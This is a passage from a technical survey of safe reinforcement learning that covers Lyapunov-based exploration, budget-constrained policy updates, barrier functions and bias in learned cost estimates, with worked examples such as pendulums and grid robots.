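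The theoretical version of the method collects all state-action pairs that pass the test. It then picks the policy that achieves the largest c while choosing a passing action at every grid point of the level set. Each policy is certified with its own region, so a new policy doesn't rely on a certificate computed for an old one. But searching over all policies with a bounded Lipschitz constant is intractable, and the size of the region doesn't measure how well the policy performs its task.

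The agent also needs data on actions that its current policy wouldn't take. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore let it try other actions under a weaker condition. Action a is allowed at state x if the upper bound on v at the next state is at most c, which keeps the system in the certified region. The current policy can then take over and bring the system back.

Suppose the certified region in the example is |x| ≤ 1 and the system is at 0.4. With an uncertainty of 0.05, the agent may take any action between −1.35 and 0.55. An action of 0.55 moves the system to 0.95, which is farther from the target but still safe. Perkins and Barto's pendulum agent could not take a step that raised its Lyapunov function, but this method allows v to rise for a step if a policy is certified to bring the system back from the state it reaches.

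Among the allowed pairs, the agent measures the one with the widest gap between the upper and lower bounds on the next v. The measurement narrows the bounds, so more pairs pass the test and the certified region grows, which lets the agent take measurements in places that were previously off limits. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) emphasises that the safe region depends on the worst transitions possible under the model, while the model depends on data that can only be collected inside the safe region. Its method looks for a balance between the two, with the largest safe region for a given model and the most accurate model that exploration inside that region can produce.

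### How far exploration gets

Theorem 4 of the 2017 article covers both safety and exploration. Its safety guarantee holds for all rounds simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Under this guarantee, each certified level set lies inside its policy's true region of attraction, and every allowed experiment leads to a state inside that region, so the agent can recover from every experiment.

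The exploration guarantee compares the agent with a hypothetical explorer that starts from the same S₀ and obeys the same safety rules. At any pair it can safely visit, this explorer learns the value of v after one step to within an error ε. It uses the known Lipschitz constants to decide which neighbouring pairs are also safe, then repeats the process from the larger set until it can add no more. According to the theorem, after finitely many measurements the agent's set of safe pairs contains every pair this explorer finds, and it never contains a pair that an explorer with ε = 0 would not find.

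For this part, Berkenkamp and colleagues restrict the actions to a finite grid as well, and they assume that g belongs to a class of smooth functions matched to the Gaussian process. As long as the safe set stays the same, repeated measurements at the most uncertain pair eventually bring every gap below ε. Then either some new pair qualifies as safe or the agent's safe set already contains the explorer's. Since the grid is finite, the safe set can grow only finitely many times.

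The number of measurements n has to satisfy

n / (β²γ) ≥ C p L_v² (N + 1) / ε².

Here p is the number of state variables, N is the number of grid pairs that the perfect explorer could reach, C depends on the measurement noise, and γ measures how much n observations can reveal about g. (The theorem's statement in Berkenkamp's thesis has L_v² in the denominator, but the proof has it in the numerator.) Because β and γ both tend to grow with n, halving ε takes more than four times as many measurements. N can also be very large, because it counts pairs on a grid over states and actions together. The bound proves that exploration finishes, but it's far too loose to give a useful estimate of when.

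The theorem also doesn't guarantee the system's largest region of attraction, because the imaginary explorer it uses for comparison has the same v, grid and Lipschitz constants. If the true region is long and thin and the level sets of v are round, the certified region stops growing when its circular boundary first touches the edge of the true region.

A more practical difficulty is that the theorem assumes the agent can measure any allowed pair next, regardless of the system's current state. A real pendulum can reach a given angle and speed only by swinging there. Berkenkamp calls the scheme idealised for this reason, and because the agent must be back in the safe set after a single step. The thesis then presents a version that plans several steps ahead. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) also covers exploration over longer trajectories. Its agent follows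 a policy that is safe under every model still consistent with the data and takes a measurement where the uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The paper proves that this explores the dynamics as far as safety permits, up to a chosen tolerance, in a bounded total time. This method also assumes an initial safe set, which the designer can construct by sampling possible dynamics and finding one Lyapunov function near the target that works for all of them.

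### The practical algorithm

The version that Berkenkamp and colleagues actually ran gives up the exploration guarantee and keeps the safety argument. Each round has five steps:

1. Train the policy by gradient descent to lower its expected task cost, with a penalty on U(x) − v(x) + L_Δv τ, the quantity that the test requires to be negative.
2. Hold the policy fixed and find the largest c for which the grid test succeeds.
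3. Work out which actions keep the system inside this level set in the worst case.
4. Choose the most uncertain of these state-action pairs and drive the system there, with the new policy as a backup.
5. Add the measured transition to the Gaussian process.

The penalty in step 1 has a fixed weight of 1. Similar penalties proved unreliable as a safety measure in ordinary Lagrangian training, but here the penalty only steers training towards a policy that is likely to pass step 2. The guarantee comes from step 2, which takes place after training, and it holds regardless of how training went. A badly trained policy gets a small certified region. If the region is smaller than before, the agent can return to the previous policy, whose certificate is still valid because the probability 1 − δ covers all rounds jointly.

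The exploration guarantee no longer holds because gradient descent may miss the policy with the largest region. The agent also samples only actions close to those of the current policy. Gradient descent changes the policy a little at a time, so measurements of very different actions would rarely help enlarge the region in the next round.

### Two pendulum experiments

Both articles report tests of their method on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. The motor is weak, so beyond a certain angle the pendulum falls whatever the controller does.

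In the 2016 experiment that angle was 30 degrees. The pendulum weighed 0.15 kg, but the prior model assumed 0.10 kg, left out friction and replaced the true dynamics with a linear approximation. Berkenkamp and colleagues designed a standard linear controller for this model and used the quadratic Lyapunov function that comes with it. S₀ contained angles of up to 5 degrees and speeds of up to 10 degrees per second. Using the prior model alone would give a region of attraction larger than the true one, including states from which the pendulum falls. After 100 measurements, the region from the grid test lay inside the true one. It was noticeably smaller than it could have been, partly because of the grid margin, even with τ at 0.002.

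That comparison is the best evidence in either article for the extra work of including the model's possible error in the calculation. With the same Lyapunov function, the uncorrected model gave an unsafe region, and including the error gave a safe one.

In the 2017 experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues also learned the policy. The prior model again had too low a mass and no friction, and the best policy for that model pushed too weakly, performed poorly and had only a small region of attraction. They replaced this policy with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units each, computed a conservative Lipschitz constant for the network, and used the policy's value function as v. After 50 data points, all collected inside the certified regions, the certified region was larger than the initial one and still inside the true region of attraction. The new policy also brought the pendulum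 upright much more effectively than the first.

The simulated pendulum experiment fixed β at 2 to speed up learning, instead of using the more cautious value from the theory, so the theorem's joint probability doesn't apply to the plotted region. Because the pendulum was simulated, the true region of attraction could be computed and used to confirm that the plotted region was safe. On a physical pendulum, the only check available before the experiment would have been the model's own confidence bounds.

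## Do the budget guarantee and the stability guarantee mean the same thing?

The two guarantees differ, and neither implies the other. Chow and colleagues limit the harm a policy does on average, while Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that a system returns to a target state. Both methods use a non-negative function of the state and a one-step inequality, but their conditions differ in almost every other way.

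| | Constraint Lyapunov function L | Stability Lyapunov function v |
|---|---|---|
| Target state | None is needed | v is zero at the target and positive elsewhere |
| Change in one step | On average, L falls by at least the current safety cost, which may be zero | v falls at every state except the target |
| Conclusion | The expected total safety cost is at most d₀ | Every run from the level set stays there and converges |
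| Starting points | One start state, x₀ | Every state in the level set |
| Forbidden states | The agent may enter them at a cost | The system avoids them only if they lie outside the level set |

The biggest difference is that the stability guarantee requires L to fall strictly. Under the budget guarantee, L only has to avoid rising on average at states with no safety cost, which are most of the states in a typical CMDP. If an agent can't reach any hazard, L can be zero everywhere, and then it gives no information about where the agent goes.

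Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee* that the CMDP method does not address stability. For systems with random transitions, they define stability to mean that the expected squared distance from the target goes to zero. So a stability guarantee can also be a claim about averages, but it is still about the distance to a target.

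### A counterexample each way

Suppose a patrol robot leaves its charging station, crosses a wet tile with a safety cost of 1, and then circles four dry corridors until its time runs out. With a budget of 1, this policy is safe in the sense of Chow and colleagues. Setting L to 1 at the station and on the tile, and to 0 in the corridors, satisfies every condition. But the robot crosses the wet tile in every run and never settles. No stability Lyapunov function v with the station as its target can be valid in the corridors, because v would have to decrease at every step of a lap and also return to its starting value by the end of the lap.

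Conversely, a stable system can exceed its budget. The system that halves x at each step is stable from every starting point, but if all states between 3 and 5 are forbidden, a run from 8 goes straight to a forbidden state, 4. If each visit to a forbidden state has a cost of 1, this run exceeds any budget below 1.

The stability proof rules out a visit to the forbidden zone only if a certified level set lies entirely within the allowed states. Here the set |x| ≤ 2.9 does, so a run that starts in it never enters the zone. A run from 11 also avoids the zone, because it jumps from 5.5 to 2.75, but no level set of |x| can show this, since any level set that contains 11 also contains the forbidden states.

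Berkenkamp and colleagues illustrate their notion of safety with a self-driving car that must be able to recover to a reasonable speed in the middle of its lane. A car that runs onto the verge and steers back has recovered, so if the verge is dangerous, the designer has to add the lane's edges as limits on the level set.

### What the budget allows in a single run

A budget limits the average total safety cost over many runs. For a single run, Markov's inequality limits the probability of a high total. It states that a non-negative quantity with mean m is at least k with probability at most m/k. With a budget of 5, a run therefore has a total safety cost of 10 or more with probability at most 0.5, because if more than half of all runs had totals that high, they alone would push the average above 5. Similarly, at most one run in twenty can have a total of 100 or more.

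We can't improve on these figures without more information about the policy. For example, a policy with a total cost of 10 in half its runs and 0 in the rest is exactly at the limit. For totals of 5 or less, the inequality gives no information, since every run may have a total cost of exactly 5.

Chow and colleagues say the agent in their grid experiment should pass through obstacles at most d₀ times, but their constraint limits only the average across runs. With their budget of 5, an agent could spend nearly all of its 200 steps on obstacles in one run out of forty if it avoided them in the other thirty-nine.

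In the Gaussian-process method, 1 − δ is only the probability that the learned model's margins are correct. If they are wrong, the same fault can recur across runs. Under a budget, each new run has its own chance of harm even if the model is perfect.

### From a budget to a probability

For some hazards, a single visit is a disaster, so the number of visits doesn't matter. In an appendix, Chow and colleagues handle this case within the budget framework. They add to the state a flag s that is 1 until the agent first enters the hazardous set and 0 from then on. The safety cost is 1 if the agent is in the hazardous set while s is still 1, and 0 otherwise.

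The first visit to the hazardous set now adds 1 to the run's total and later visits add nothing, so the total is either 0 or 1. Its expected value is the probability that it equals 1, so a budget of 0.05 means that the agent reaches the hazardous set in at most 5% of runs. The proof of the budget guarantee needs no changes. After the first visit, though, the constraint no longer restricts the agent.

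Without the flag, the expected total is the expected number of steps in the hazardous set, which is at least as large as the probability of entering it. A budget below 1 still limits the probability, but it can be much stricter than necessary. For example, if an agent enters the set in 10% of runs and stays for 20 steps each time, the expected number of steps is 2.

Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, base their whole method on the version with the flag. Their agent's only task is to find the states from which it can operate safely. For a tolerance α, a policy's safe set contains all states from which the policy reaches the unsafe set with probability at most α.

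Let V(x) be this probability under the current policy, and let T(x) be the expected number of steps until the run ends or reaches the unsafe set. Huh and Yang set the auxiliary cost to a constant ε, the smallest value of (α − V(x))/T(x) over the current safe set. This gives L(x) ≤ V(x) + εT(x) ≤ α at every state in the set. If a new policy satisfies the Lyapunov inequality at every state, its probability of reaching the unsafe set from x is at most L(x). The new safe set therefore contains every state in the old one and may be larger.

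This protects a set of starting states, whereas Chow and colleagues' method protects only one. However, the state with the least room below α determines ε for all the others. If any state in the safe set is exactly at α, ε is zero and the agent can't take any extra risk to explore.

The published proposition misstates the condition it needs. It requires only that the safety cost plus the expected next value of L be at most α on the safe set, but the proof requires this sum to be at most L(x) at every state. Under the weaker condition, a policy could take a new risk below α at each of many successive steps, and the total risk could far exceed α. The update rule in Huh and Yang's algorithm uses the correct condition.

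Even with the correct condition, α limits the probability of reaching the unsafe set in each run separately. Huh and Yang set it to 0.2 in their experiments. An agent at that limit would have an 89% chance of reaching the unsafe set at least once in ten independent runs.

Huh and Yang acknowledge that their guarantees "cannot be strictly satisfied" in practice, because the agent only has estimates of V. On a simulated two-joint robot arm, their exploring agent wrongly classified 4.10% of the tested states as safe, compared with 7.30% for an agent trained in the ordinary way to avoid the unsafe set. In its best run, the exploring agent identified 77.7% of the true safe set. These results are only weak evidence for the Lyapunov constraint. The neural version replaces the inequality with a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier for each state. To save computation, Huh and Yang fixed that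 multiplier at zero for the policy that determines the exploring agent's safe set, so only the separate exploration policy was penalized.

### The inequality they share

The budget proof works because the sum of the harm done so far and the remaining allowance, L, never rises on average. Probability theorists call such a quantity a supermartingale. The sum can still rise in individual runs. For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.4, the harm starts at 0 and L at 0.4, so the sum is 0.4. With probability 0.6, the robot goes straight to the dock and the sum drops to 0. With probability 0.4, it steps onto the wet tile, where L is 1, and the sum rises to 1. The average is still 0.4.

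*Expected-Cost Analysis for Probabilistic Programs and Semantics-Level Adaption of Optional Stopping Theorems* (Wang, Hoffmann and Reps, 2021) describes the same argument as a way to bound the running cost of programs that make random choices, and shows how it can fail when costs may be negative. In the paper's example, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 with equal probability until it reaches N. Each move up costs 1 and each move down costs −1, so every completed run costs exactly N. Yet the one-step test is passed by a function that equals N − 1 until the program stops, which would suggest an expected cost of at most N − 1.

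The budget guarantee could therefore fail if a designer rewards careful behaviour by subtracting from the safety cost. The original method avoids this because its safety costs are never negative. Its limit on run length would also prevent the failure, even if costs could be negative.

Stability fits the same pattern if we set the cost at x to d(x), the amount by which a stability Lyapunov function v falls in one step from x. Then d(x) + v(x′) = v(x), so the budget inequality holds with equality. For the halving system with v(x) = |x|, the cost at x is 0.5|x|. The total cost of a run from 8 is 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 8, which equals v(8).

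Setting the cost to 1 for each step outside a target set gives a bound on time. Qu, Blanchet and Glynn (2025), in *Deep Learning for Markov Chains*, start from a standard result about random processes, which says that with this cost, any non-negative function that satisfies the one-step inequality is an upper bound on the expected number of steps to reach the set. If each step before the delivery robot reached the dock cost 1, a budget of 10 would guarantee that it arrived within 10 steps on average. But the result covers only the arrival, so a system that can leave the target set might do so immediately.

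The patrol robot never settles at its station because the safety cost in the corridors is zero, so it can keep circling there without using any of its budget. A cost on every step away from the station would force it to return, but that cost would measure delay instead of harm, so a designer who cares about both needs two constraints.

### Functions that certify staying in a set

Control engineers use a separate tool, the barrier function, to ensure that a system never enters a forbidden state. In *Control Barrier Functions*, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) distinguish safety (bad things do not happen) from liveness (good things eventually happen), and they count convergence to a target as liveness. For safety they use a barrier function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

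In the simplest version, h may fall, but never at a rate greater than its current value. Suppose h is a robot's distance from a wall in metres. At 2 metres the robot may approach at up to 2 metres per second, at half a metre at up to half a metre per second, and at the wall it may not approach at all. It may stop anywhere or drive alongside the wall forever.

A level set of a stability Lyapunov function would also keep the robot away from the wall if it lay inside the safe set. Ames and colleagues consider this overly restrictive, because the system then can't leave any of the smaller level sets either. Once the robot had moved closer to its target, as measured by v, it could never move further away, even if it had plenty of room.

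The two kinds of function are more closely related if the target can be a set of states instead of a single state. Liu (2020) proved in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* that every robustly safe system has a barrier function that is also a Lyapunov function for such a set. The designer still has to find that function.

In systems with random transitions, barrier functions bound the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a non-negative function that doesn't rise on average. If the function is at most 0.1 at the starting states and at least 1 at the unsafe ones, that probability is at most 0.1. Chen, Li and Yin (2025), in *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates*, examine functions whose expected value may rise by up to β per step, which adds β to the bound for every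 step of the run. With a starting value of 0.01 and β = 0.001, the bound reaches 0.11 after 100 steps. They show that such a function is an upper bound on the exact probability of becoming unsafe, which dynamic programming could compute in principle. Huh and Yang's L bounds the same kind of probability in the same way, but it may not rise on average.

The names therefore don't match the guarantees very well. Kushwaha and Biron include both stability and constraint satisfaction in safety, and they associate Lyapunov functions with stability and barrier functions with constraint satisfaction. Their formal definition requires a Lyapunov function to be positive everywhere except at one desired state, so the patrol robot's L, which is zero in all four corridors, doesn't qualify. When the safety cost is an indicator of a hazard, a constraint Lyapunov function is more like the barrier functions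 of Chen and colleagues than the function that Berkenkamp and colleagues test on their grid.

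## What happens to the budget guarantee when cost values are learned?

When a neural network estimates the cost values, the Lyapunov inequality holds only approximately, and the budget guarantee weakens to a bound that includes the network's error. Small violations of the inequality add up over a run, so even a fairly accurate network can allow a policy that is far over budget.

### How small errors add up

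Let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1. Suppose the learned function L satisfies the inequality under the new policy only up to an error η(x):

d(x) + γ E[L(x′)] ≤ L(x) + η(x).

Substituting this inequality into itself step by step, as in the exact proof, gives

expected discounted cost ≤ L(x₀) + E[η(x₀) + γη(x₁) + γ²η(x₂) + …].

If η(x) is at most a constant η everywhere, the extra term is at most η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.05, this bound is 5, which equals the whole budget in Chow and colleagues' grid experiment, even though 0.05 is only a twentieth of the cost of hitting one obstacle. Without discounting, the bound is also 5 for a run of 100 steps.

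This is the worst case, in which the inequality fails by the full 0.05 at every step. If η(x) is positive at some states and negative at others, the errors partly cancel.

The new policy visits the states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, whereas the training data came from earlier policies. Suppose the inequality fails by 0.5 in one corner of the grid and holds exactly elsewhere, and that 1% of the training data comes from that corner. The average error in the data is 0.005, which suggests an extra cost of about 0.5 over 100 undiscounted steps. But if the new policy spends half of its 100 steps in the corner, the extra cost can reach 25.

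### The learned algorithms and their estimates

Chow and colleagues propose two algorithms for unknown dynamics. SDQN, a safe version of deep Q-learning, corresponds to safe value iteration, and SDPI corresponds to safe policy iteration. Both train three networks on stored transitions to estimate the task cost of each action in each state, the future safety cost, and the number of steps left in the run. They use the exact method's constant slack ε, which is the unused budget divided by the expected length of a run, but compute it from the networks' estimates instead of the true values.

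The estimated Lyapunov value of an action, Q_L(x, a), is its estimated safety cost plus ε times its estimated number of remaining steps. At each state in a batch, the algorithm uses these values to solve the same small linear program as in safe policy iteration, which gives a probability for each action. It then trains a policy network to imitate these probabilities, a step called distillation. Distillation adds error because a network that imitates a safe policy imperfectly may break the constraint even when every cost estimate is right.

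If the estimated safety cost from the start state x₀ is too low by 1 and everything else is correct, the total slack is one unit too large, and the new policy's cost can reach d₀ + 1. If the estimated step count is half the true number, the algorithm distributes twice the unused budget. Neither error shows up in the learned L, because the formula for ε sets L(x₀) to d₀ regardless of the networks' errors.

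Errors in the action values are potentially worse, because they can recur at every step. If the network underestimates all actions at a state by the same amount, the error cancels, because the inequality weights each action value by the difference between the new policy's probability and the baseline's, and these differences sum to zero. If each action value is off by at most e, the inequality fails by at most 2e times the total variation distance between the two policies. SDPI can optionally limit this distance by mixing a fraction α of the new policy into the old one. With α = 0.1, the error from one update is at most 0.2e per state, but the next update can add to it.

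### Why optimisation finds the underestimates

Errors that average zero over all actions don't average zero over the actions an optimiser selects. Suppose that at some state the slack is 0.6 and each of ten shortcuts adds an expected safety cost of 1. The baseline takes none of them, so the agent should take a shortcut at most 60% of the time. If the network independently estimates each shortcut's cost as 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the chance that at least one estimate is 0.5 is 1,023 in 1,024, and the agent is then allowed to take that shortcut every time.

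*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in Lagrangian training, where an agent that is over budget looks for the actions with the lowest estimated cost. The minimum of several noisy estimates is, on average, below the true minimum. Training then spreads this underestimate to earlier states, because the estimate for each state is part of the training target for the states before it.

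Wu and colleagues also explain why a cost estimate has to be more accurate than a reward estimate. An agent only needs to rank the actions correctly to choose the best one, but to stay within a budget it has to compare a cost with a fixed limit. A network that estimates every safety cost at half its true value ranks all actions correctly but can let the agent incur twice the permitted cost.

An agent tries actions whose cost it underestimates and collects data that corrects the estimates, but it avoids actions whose cost it overestimates, so those errors can persist. Online training therefore tends to remove the underestimates, which are the dangerous errors, but only after the agent has acted on them.

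### The delivery robot with a wrong estimate

In the exact example, the delivery robot had a budget of 0.4, and its probability p of crossing the wet tile rose towards 0.4 without exceeding it. Suppose a network estimates the tile's safety cost as 0.5 instead of 1, and every other estimate is right. A policy's true expected cost is p, but its estimated cost is 0.5p.

| Update | Slack ε | Learned L at the tile | New p (true cost) | Estimated cost |
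|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 0.123 | 0.623 | 0.642 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.048 | 0.548 | 0.730 | 0.365 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.400 |

The robot is over budget after one update and approaches twice the budget, while its estimated cost never exceeds 0.4. The baseline never crosses the tile, so the start-state estimate was exactly right before the first update, and the violation after that update comes entirely from the action values.

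The error formula accounts for the whole excess. In the first update, L at the tile is 0.9 and the true cost there is 1, so the inequality fails by 0.1. The robot reaches the tile with probability 0.444, which adds 0.044 to its expected cost. The slack adds 0.4 to L at the tile, which offsets most of the network's error. As the slack runs out, the inequality fails by more, and the excess in the second update is 0.242.

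The designer could detect the problem with fresh Monte Carlo runs, letting the robot follow its current policy and averaging the real costs. Over 100 runs, the second policy would have an average cost of about 0.64, give or take 0.05, which is clearly over the budget of 0.4. The first policy's violation is much harder to detect, because reliably distinguishing its average cost of 0.444 from 0.4 would take about a thousand runs. The robot would cross the wet tile in more than 400 of them.

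If the designer used a precise Monte Carlo average in the formula for ε, the slack would become negative whenever the robot was over budget. The probability p would then move through 0.444, 0.379, 0.409 and 0.396 before settling at 0.4. This would correct the final policy but not all the earlier ones, because the tile's action value would still be wrong. Each average also measures only the policy that produced it, so the designer can't use it to certify the next policy in advance.

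### What the grid experiments showed

Chow and colleagues tested SDQN and SDPI on their 25 by 25 grid, with budgets of 1 and 5. The agent's input was either its position or an image of the whole map. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the algorithms replaced the baseline policy after every 50 runs.

Both algorithms solved the task and sometimes earned returns close to those of the same methods without a safety constraint. Once training had found a safe policy, all later policies stayed safe. The Lagrangian method often had lower returns and was more likely to exceed the budget during training, even though Chow and colleagues had chosen its multiplier by an extensive search.

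However, Chow and colleagues started the runs from a randomised baseline policy to make the task harder. Both algorithms list a policy within budget as a required input, and the proof by induction starts from that policy. The experiment therefore didn't test the claim that a safe starting policy leads to safe policies throughout. It showed that the algorithms could recover from a poor start and then stay within budget, which is useful, though no theorem guarantees it. A negative slack may explain the recovery, since it requires the next policy to have a lower estimated cost than the baseline at every state. No policy can meet that requirement at a state where all actions have the same cost. The later continuous-control algorithms include a safeguard update for policies that are over budget.

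In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) ran SDQN on a similar grid with the same network sizes and learning rate. They report that it reached a safe policy only at the end of training, both on this grid and on a 16 by 16 grid with eight moving obstacles, where the agent could see only part of the map.

Chow and colleagues say that SDPI keeps properties such as safety during training if the approximation errors are low. For a budget of 5 over 100 steps, the error formula implies that the inequality must fail by less than 0.005 per step, on average, along the new policy's path to keep the possible excess below a tenth of the budget.

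### Measurements of the bias

Wu and colleagues measured the bias in the cost estimates of SAC-Lag, a Lagrangian method that reuses data from earlier policies. At various points in training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the cost network's estimate. On both example tasks, the network severely underestimated the cost and the agent often broke its constraint.

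Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, made the same comparison using 1,000 episodes for two other methods: constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy, and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Both consistently underestimated costs in several environments. CPO learns from data that its current policy has just collected, so old data can't be the only cause of the bias.

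These measurements don't cover SDQN or SDPI. The cost networks in these algorithms estimate the cost of the current policy and don't take a minimum over actions during training, which removes one source of the bias. But the algorithms still use the estimates to select each new policy, so they favour actions whose cost the network underestimates and probably don't avoid the bias entirely.

### Pessimistic estimates

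The obvious remedy is to overestimate costs on purpose. Wu and colleagues train several cost networks on the same data from different initial weights, and use the mean of their estimates plus k standard deviations. Without the added standard deviations, the agent broke its constraint significantly more often, and on two tasks it never settled on a policy within budget.

The spread between the networks measures how much their predictions differ, not how wrong they are. On a task where costs were rare, the pessimistic estimate wasn't above the true cost early in training. This is a serious limitation for safety, because networks trained on almost no accidents can all predict a cost close to zero.

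Wu and colleagues prove only one proposition, which concerns a separate part of their method, an extra penalty that damps oscillations. It shows that the policy and the multiplier change more and more slowly near a local optimum, but not that the policy is within budget. They tested the method on a real advertising platform, where the policy bids for advertisers who each have a target return. In the last two of four weeks, its violation rates were 18.2% and 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the other methods.

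Pessimism is especially common when an agent learns from a fixed dataset, because it can't discover its mistakes by acting. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) uses a similar ensemble, even though this leaves fewer policies to choose from. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) trains the cost network to give unsafe and unfamiliar actions a value above a set threshold.

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a network to overestimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Before each step, the agent samples actions until it finds one with a low enough estimate, and if none qualifies it takes the least risky one it has found. In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced failure rates by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. With high probability, the failure probability after each update is at most

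χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) γ ε_C/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the permitted failure probability, ζ is the sampling error, and Δ is the average amount by which the network overestimates the risk of an action. The last term accounts for the change of policy, where δ limits the size of the update and ε_C is the largest expected change in risk at any state. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε_C at 0.01, this term is about 14, so the bound on the failure probability is useless unless Δ is at least about 0.14. The theorem doesn't ensure that training produces such a Δ. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also point out that an agent can't avoid failure altogether if it can only learn what failure is by failing.

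Gao and colleagues instead store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add a cost to states that resemble them. They scale this cost by comparing the network's estimates with the costs of sampled runs. In their experiments, the bias in the estimates came close to zero and violations fell. Replacing the added cost with a fixed constant worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more frequent violations than a constant of 3.

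The article's worst-case bound on the safety cost has the same last term as the bound above. Its proof also assumes that the cost values in the constraint are exact, although the article's measurements show that learned cost values are biased. A second theorem proves that the cost estimates converge to the right values, but only for a finite problem in which a table stores every value and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

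### Adding a separate safety check

Jeddi and colleagues add a Transformer network and an ensemble to SDQN. The Transformer gives the agent a memory of earlier steps. The ensemble predicts the probability of a constraint violation over the next few steps, and the agent picks the actions with the lowest weighted sum of that probability and its uncertainty. In their grid tests, this agent met its constraint from the earliest episodes and had higher returns than SDQN. The comparison doesn't show how much each component contributed.

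Jeddi and colleagues prove no theorem of their own and rely on SDQN to guarantee safety during exploration, even though their results show SDQN violating the constraint for most of training. The budget proof wouldn't cover their agent even with exact cost values, because the ensemble chooses the actions and SDQN's constraint doesn't apply to them. They also give the weight on uncertainty as −2,000, which, taken literally, makes the agent prefer the actions it is least sure about.

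*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its agent satisfies the safety constraint in every episode of training. The agent has a fallback policy that it can switch to at any time. Before each step, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. If the total is below the budget, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the fallback policy's action.

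The theorem holds because the pessimistic estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty in a learned dynamics model. To account for errors that could build up over the run, the penalty contains the factor γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 when γ = 0.99. The guarantee depends on the model's error margins being correct, an assumption that Berkenkamp and colleagues also make.

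## How do the continuous-control algorithms work, and did they stay within budget?

SDQN and SDPI solve a small linear program at each state, with one variable per action. This works for an agent that picks one of four moves on a grid, but a robot's motors accept any torque within a range. In 2019, Chow and colleagues extended the method to continuous states and actions with two algorithms, θ-projection and a-projection. Both replace the exact Lyapunov inequality with approximations, and neither keeps the budget guarantee. On simple simulated robots, the algorithms mostly settled below their limits, but on a harder navigation task, every method finished above its limit.

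### One inequality for every state

The policy is now a neural network with parameters θ, and training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the expected task cost. Chow and colleagues combine their constraints with two standard training methods. DDPG reuses data from earlier policies, while PPO learns only from the current policy's runs and penalises large changes to the policy.

Let Q(x, a) be the expected discounted safety cost of taking action a in state x and following the baseline from then on. With a constant slack ε, the Lyapunov inequality at x is

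average Q(x, a) under the new policy − average Q(x, a) under the baseline ≤ ε,

where ε = (1 − γ)(d₀ − D(x₀)). If γ is 0.99 and the baseline leaves 10 units of its budget unused, ε is 0.1. The slack adds the same amount to the Lyapunov value of every action, so it cancels out of the difference. The agent therefore needs only a cost critic and the number ε.

The budget proof would apply unchanged if the inequality held at every state. But a continuous system has infinitely many states, each with its own inequality containing an integral over all possible actions.

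### θ-projection

This algorithm restricts the change in the network's parameters. Let θ_B be the baseline's parameters, and let G(x) be the gradient of the policy's average Q(x, a) with respect to θ, taken at θ_B. For a small change in the parameters, the inequality at x is approximately

(θ − θ_B) · G(x) ≤ ε.

The agent can estimate G(x) from samples instead of computing the integral. However, the approximation ignores an error that grows with the square of the parameter change, so even with a perfect critic the true inequality can fail at any state. Chow and colleagues penalise large changes and assume the remaining error is small, but they don't bound it.

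There are still infinitely many states. Requiring the inequality at the worst state would cover them all, but taking a maximum can make training unstable. Chow and colleagues therefore average over sampled states:

(θ − θ_B) · (average of G(xᵢ)) ≤ ε.

This departs much further from the proof, which applies the inequality at each state the agent reaches. Suppose ε is 0.1, γ is 0.99, and the baseline spends a tenth of its discounted time at a doorway. If the new policy raises the average Q by 1 at the doorway and leaves it unchanged elsewhere, the average increase is 0.1 and the policy satisfies the constraint. But if the new policy spends half of its discounted time at the doorway, its total cost rises by 0.5/(1 − γ) = 50, five times the unused budget of 10.

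Substituting the formula for ε and dividing by 1 − γ turns the averaged constraint into

D(x₀) + (θ − θ_B) · (average of G(xᵢ)) / (1 − γ) ≤ d₀.

The left side estimates the new policy's total safety cost as if it visited the same states as the baseline. Chow and colleagues point out that this constraint is the same one used in constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an earlier method. The Lyapunov approach first splits one constraint on the whole run into a constraint at each state, but the averaging merges them again.

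According to *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), CPO has a worst-case bound on how far an update can exceed the budget. This is weaker than a guarantee of staying within it. θ-projection also leaves out CPO's line search, which shortens an update until it passes a check on sampled data.

### a-projection

The other algorithm corrects the actions and leaves θ unconstrained. The network proposes an action a_θ, and an extra layer replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the Lyapunov inequality. Dalal and colleagues proposed such a safety layer in 2018 for constraints on a single step. Chow and colleagues use the inequality to extend it to the cost of a whole run.

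To make the correction easy to compute, they approximate Q by a straight line around the baseline's action a_B. If g is the gradient of Q with respect to the action at a_B, the constraint becomes

g · (a − a_B) ≤ ε.

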